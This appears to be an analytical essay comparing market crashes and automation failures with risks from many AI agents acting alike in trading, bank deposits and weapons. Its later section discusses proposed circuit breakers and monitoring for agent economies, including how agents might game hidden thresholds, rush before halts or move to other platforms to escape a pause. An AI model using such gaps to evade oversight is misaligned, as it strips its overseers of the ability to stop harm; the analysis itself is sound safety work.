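Correlated decisions can be dangerous even if each one is sensible. Suppose each of 100 funds has a 10% chance of selling in a given hour. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that 30 or more will sell is about 1 in 40 million. If they all follow the same rule, which triggers sales in 10% of hours, the average is still ten, but all 100 sell at once. Dealers with enough money to buy from 30 funds would almost never run out if the funds decided independently, but would run out in one hour out of ten under the shared rule.

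Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a similar argument about AI agents. If many agents run on one model, a fault in that model affects them all, so adding more agents does not reduce that risk. Their numbers are only illustrative, but users of portfolio insurance in 1987 faced much the same risk.

Similar decisions can also steady a market. In 1991 leading German banks agreed to quote prices for Bund futures in Frankfurt, which helped the young market survive. A single seller can also cause a sharp fall. One mistaken order at Citigroup probably did most of the damage to European share prices on 2 May 2022. The trouble in 1987 was that all the insured funds needed buyers at the same time, and those buyers had limited money.

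Positive feedback made that shortage worse, as it did when the simulated agents of 2026 used stop-loss orders. But the Bund contest suggests that such loops aren't always dangerous. A similar loop emptied London's market, yet customers could trade just as well in Frankfurt. Investors trying to sell in a falling market can't all go elsewhere, because they all need buyers.

Knight's losses involved neither condition. A single program repeated the same error, and although it disturbed prices in dozens of stocks, the market as a whole kept working.

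### Speed, links and normal accidents

The same decisions do less damage if people carry them out more slowly. Under the 2026 simulation's assumptions about buyers, 400 agents that sold all their shares evenly over four minutes would lower the price of a $100 share by $6.25, even with no other sellers. Over an hour, the same sales would lower it by 42 cents.

People are often too slow to correct a program, even at a careful firm. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes Tyler Capital, a London firm whose trading strategies come from machine learning. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that the firm's network supplier used. Tyler's program kept trading from a server in Illinois, but staff could no longer monitor it at full speed. They followed a prepared procedure, decided that the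 slower backup wasn't good enough, and used the kill switch.

That took about 30 minutes. The program was working properly, and staff would probably have acted faster if it had been losing money. Still, at Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost more than $300 million.

Having time to react does not guarantee safety, though. The 1987 crash built up over several days, and portfolio insurers spent the weekend before it planning more sales. In the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in trading may have been enough to stop the fall.

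The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a more general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or observe. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

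His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, retells it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck. All of this happened within 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

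The flash crash of May 2010 fits Perrow's description well. The fund's algorithm, the fast resellers and the arbitrageurs mostly did what their owners had intended, but together they spread a fall in one futures contract to individual shares. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares markets to a nuclear plant for this reason, and argues that the crash was not a fluke.

Citigroup's accident fits less well. Auditors and supervisors had complained about its controls for years, and a simple limit on the whole basket would have stopped the order. China's circuit breaker wasn't especially complex either. Its two thresholds were too close together, and its designers could have estimated the consequences beforehand.

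Perrow's theory may therefore make some accidents sound more inevitable than they are. Collins points out in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that Perrow spends much of his own book criticising bad management, which suggests that better management would make many such systems safer. Other researchers have studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. The researchers credit habits such as reporting small failures and letting the person with the most expertise take charge. Tyler Capital had adopted similar habits.

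Tight links between markets spread trouble in 2010, but cutting a link can be just as harmful. On 19 October 1987, futures fell far below the value of the underlying shares after many arbitrageurs had stopped trading between the two. In 2016, some currency dealers apparently stopped quoting sterling when a trading pause in Chicago left them without the price they relied on. Links also bring in buyers, as when traders used the S&P 500 pit to support the new E-Mini contract.

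### Helpers, limits and people out of practice

In May 2010 market makers in individual shares could stop offering realistic prices whenever they liked, and many had good reasons to. Trading programs often compare the data an exchange sends them directly with the slower public feed, and stop if the two differ. That afternoon the New York exchange's direct feed ran about 0.008 seconds late, while the public data for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average.

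The official inquiry did not identify these data pauses as a dominant cause of the crash, but Min and Borch cite later research that describes them as critical. A firm is right to stop trading when it doesn't trust its data, but if most firms stop at once, customers have nobody to sell to.

Min and Borch suggest giving market makers stronger duties to keep quoting. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME's Amsterdam exchange excused them during extreme volatility. But the evidence from 1987 is discouraging. Many of New York's specialists sold despite their duty to buy, while Chicago's locals, who had no such duty, bought for much of the Monday. A duty to quote does little unless the firm has enough capital to carry it out.

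The clearest evidence for putting a hard limit outside the program that makes the decision comes from Knight and the simulated AI agents. Knight had no such limit that worked. In the simulation, a limit on each agent removed all the extra damage from the large sale. Citigroup's accident is evidence against relying on such limits alone, because most of a huge basket of stocks got through its limit on each stock.

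Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, doubted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people can take over when a program fails. She noticed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then goes long periods without practice and must step in when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

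Watching the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, asking its staff to check those decisions as they happen gives them what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

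The US Navy found a related problem after the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017. Its review, quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), criticised designers for adding automation without considering how it would affect operators skilled with the older equipment.

New York's specialists had a similar experience when the Hybrid Market began in 2006. The exchange's daily auctions keep its market makers in practice. Bainbridge suggested a similar remedy, which was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift.

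The main counterexample is Frankfurt, whose market kept working through the turbulent autumn of 1998 even though it had never had a floor and so had no floor traders who could take over by hand. Practice doesn't guarantee success either, since the specialists ran auctions every day and still struggled in the 1987 crash.

Bainbridge preferred automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For processes that can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

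### Outside the exchange

Stopping a market for a few minutes usually does relatively little harm. An exchange can stop trading at a central point and cancel some trades afterwards, everyone can see the price, and the losses are in money. Other activities that people might hand to AI agents have only some of these advantages.

| | Exchange trading | Agents that buy and negotiate | Bank deposits moved by agents | Weapons |
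|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central place to stop | Yes, but often one of several | Partly: a platform or payment network | Partly: each bank or payment system | None that both sides obey |
| Way to undo mistakes | For some trades | Refunds for some purchases | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | None for a death |
| Public price | Yes | Seldom for private deals | No | No |
| Losses in money | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only in small part |

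Payment companies might be able to halt some of what shopping agents do. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* reports that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have released tools that let agents pay on a user's behalf. A payment network that can recognise agents' payments could pause them, and buyers can often return goods. Signed contracts would be harder to undo, and so would the release of confidential information that an agent revealed while negotiating. If 10,000 agents accepted the same misleading offer, each owner might see only one disappointing purchase, and there would be no public price from which others could notice the problem.

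Some purchases also have physical consequences. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which agents trade electricity in a smart grid, and identifies herding and unspoken collusion as risks. If such trading caused a blackout, the grid operator could not undo it, even though it might be able to cancel the trades.

AI agents that manage bank deposits could cause something closer to the 1987 crash. In a scenario from Fintech Takes, a banking publication, many customers with uninsured deposits tell their agents to minimise the risk of loss. The bank then publishes bad news. Each agent decides separately to move its owner's money, and together they cause a run. Agents built on the same language model would be especially likely to react alike.

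Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and $1.5 billion in cash. If agents manage 20% of the deposits and move them all out within a few minutes, the bank needs $2 billion and runs out of cash, even if its loans are sound.

Halts are less suitable for banks than for exchanges. In a share market, a lower price eventually attracts buyers, but deposits have no price that can fall in this way. Depositors who withdraw early get all their money, while those who withdraw late may not, so a rumour that withdrawals are about to stop gives everyone a reason to hurry.

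The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) lists other tools, including deposit insurance, access to central bank funding, more liquid assets and procedures for dealing with a failing bank. It warns that each has undesirable side effects. Deposit insurance looks particularly useful here, because an agent told to avoid losses has little reason to move an insured deposit.

Rules for banks may not cover these agents. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) reports that US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance for banks on managing the risks of models. Guidance on a bank's own models might not have applied to a customer's agent anyway. The bank may also be unable to tell whether the customer or an agent ordered a transfer.

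Weapons lack nearly all of the market's advantages. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre used the flash crash to explain a "flash war". He imagined thousands of drones on each side reacting to each other faster than their commanders could follow, so that the fighting escalates before anyone has decided to escalate it. Both sides might prefer to keep people in control but fear losing to a faster opponent, much as trading firms compete to be millionths of a second faster. Exchanges responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers that pause trading, but armies at war have no outside authority that can pause the fighting.

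Scharre's CNAS report adds that the damage depends on how often a machine can repeat its mistake. If a person approves each strike, software that misidentifies targets may cause one bad strike before the person stops using it. A fully autonomous drone with the same fault could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and a fleet with the same software could make the same mistake everywhere, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

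Human approval doesn't always help. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. Patriots shot down another friendly aircraft the following week, so two of their 11 engagements in that war were against their own side.

The error rate per encounter was probably tiny, since coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. But if a system has a one-in-a-million chance of shooting each time it observes a friendly aircraft, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in a million observations.

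The flash war remains hypothetical. Scharre acknowledges that militaries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s but have not used them widely in their automatic modes, so there is little experience to learn from. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a sceptical 2018 study, rates the real danger behind commonly discussed fears as low, because military forces use weapons as part of a larger process. That argument was reasonable for the weapons of the time, but it would be weaker if armies automated more of that process to gain speed.

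### Circuit breakers for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply several market safeguards to AI agents. They worry that many agents with limited abilities could together do things none could do alone. They propose keeping agents in a controlled market whose connections to the outside world pass through monitored gateways.

The proposed circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The system would first raise costs for the agents involved or slow them down. In a serious case it could pause all non-essential activity, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

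A sudden rise in transactions would have been a useful warning in 2010, when fast traders were passing contracts back and forth just before the pause. But such a rise could also occur on an ordinary busy day. In the 2026 simulation, a freeze designed for crashes interrupted Gemini agents more than twice per calm hour on average.

Gradual steps can also cause a rush if they are close together. After the 15-minute halt in China, investors knew that trading might soon close for the day. An agent whose costs suddenly rise might also hurry to finish before a full pause. Tomašev and colleagues would hide details of the monitoring from agents to prevent gaming. This would make it harder for agents to rush to act before a threshold is reached, although they might learn from earlier halts. It would also make it harder for their owners to plan.

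An open-ended halt gives people time to find a fault, which a 15-minute halt might not. But owners with unfinished business would not know when they could act again, which could strengthen any magnet effect (a rush to act before a halt begins).

The safeguard also depends on keeping most of the agents in one place. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in 2010, sellers could go to other exchanges with worse prices. Agents that can move to another platform could likewise keep causing problems there. Even a complete pause might hurt systems that rely on the agents' answers, just as halts in share trading made funds hard to value in August 2015.

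Tomašev and colleagues also suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents. If each message cost a tenth of a cent, an agent that sent five messages to each of 40 sellers would pay 20 cents, while one that flooded the market with a million messages would pay $1,000. This would discourage spam on a normal day, but in a crisis a higher tax might drive away agents that were buying or offering help. It would be safer to exempt those agents if the system could identify them reliably.

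A simple kill switch would miss tasks that an agent has passed to other agents. The researchers also propose that an overseer be able to find and stop those tasks, and restart them safely if the stop was a mistake. They accept that human approval of important actions may become impractical when there are too many of them.

Pauses cannot help with harm that is permanent as soon as it happens. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of monitoring or intervention while agents are running changes the risk of such harm. This follows largely from their assumption that no check can catch the action in time, so we can't tell from the proof how many real dangers are of this kind. For such dangers, Nagaraj and Lee recommend prevention, including less dependence on any single model. Exchanges already use some prevention. For example, a price band blocks a trade at one cent before it happens.

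The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes adapting the circuit breakers for individual stocks to military AI. An army could build an automatic stop into its own systems, but switching off its air defences may leave people unprotected, whereas Tyler Capital could leave the market for half a day and lose only some trading. Two rivals could agree in advance to pause together if each trusted the other to do it.

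Any of these additions could also fail in new ways. Perrow thought that safeguards often make a system more complicated and so create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, which makes it hard to identify causes. If fast programs are involved in nearly every crash and nearly every quiet day, speed alone explains very little. Funds used portfolio insurance for about five years before October 1987, and automated share markets kept working through the autumn of 2008. Min and Borch cite estimates of about 14 small flash crashes every trading day in the US, or roughly 3,500 a year, most of which go largely unnoticed.

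The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why a fall became severe than for predicting when one will happen. Researchers could learn more by comparing the small crashes that spread with the many that didn't.

Markets were also fragile when people did the trading. Prices collapsed in 1929 without computers, and people still handled most trades during the 1987 crash. Human traders can all follow the same rule, run out of money or stop answering the telephone, and a fair comparison with automated markets has to include those failures. The clearer difference is how much money one error can lose. Karen Doherty's misheard order in the Chicago pit cost $10,000, while one uncorrected fault at Knight cost more than $460 million.

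The older programs may also be a poor guide to AI that reasons. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Each simulated investor had to decide whether to withdraw its money from a mutual fund that could fail if too many others withdrew. Programs that had learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund could have survived everyone leaving. Staying in had sometimes paid nothing during training, so the programs stopped choosing it after a few bad results, much as the simulated traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study stopped making large trades.

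Language models never withdrew when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about what the others would do, so the outcome was hard to predict. Giving the models private, imperfect hints about the fund's condition made their beliefs more similar and led them to act alike.

Reasoning prevented one kind of run but did not make the investors predictable. The kind of news may also matter, since in the 2026 trading simulation three different language models usually sold everything after the same bad report.

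Reasoning could be most valuable when a fixed rule is badly wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he correctly reported a malfunction. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that a language model could be trained to be cautious and consider the stakes.

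A language model might well have reached Petrov's conclusion. But Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about 50/50, and another officer might have reported an attack. People judge differently, which makes thousands of identical mistakes unlikely, but it also meant that the decision that night depended on who was on duty.
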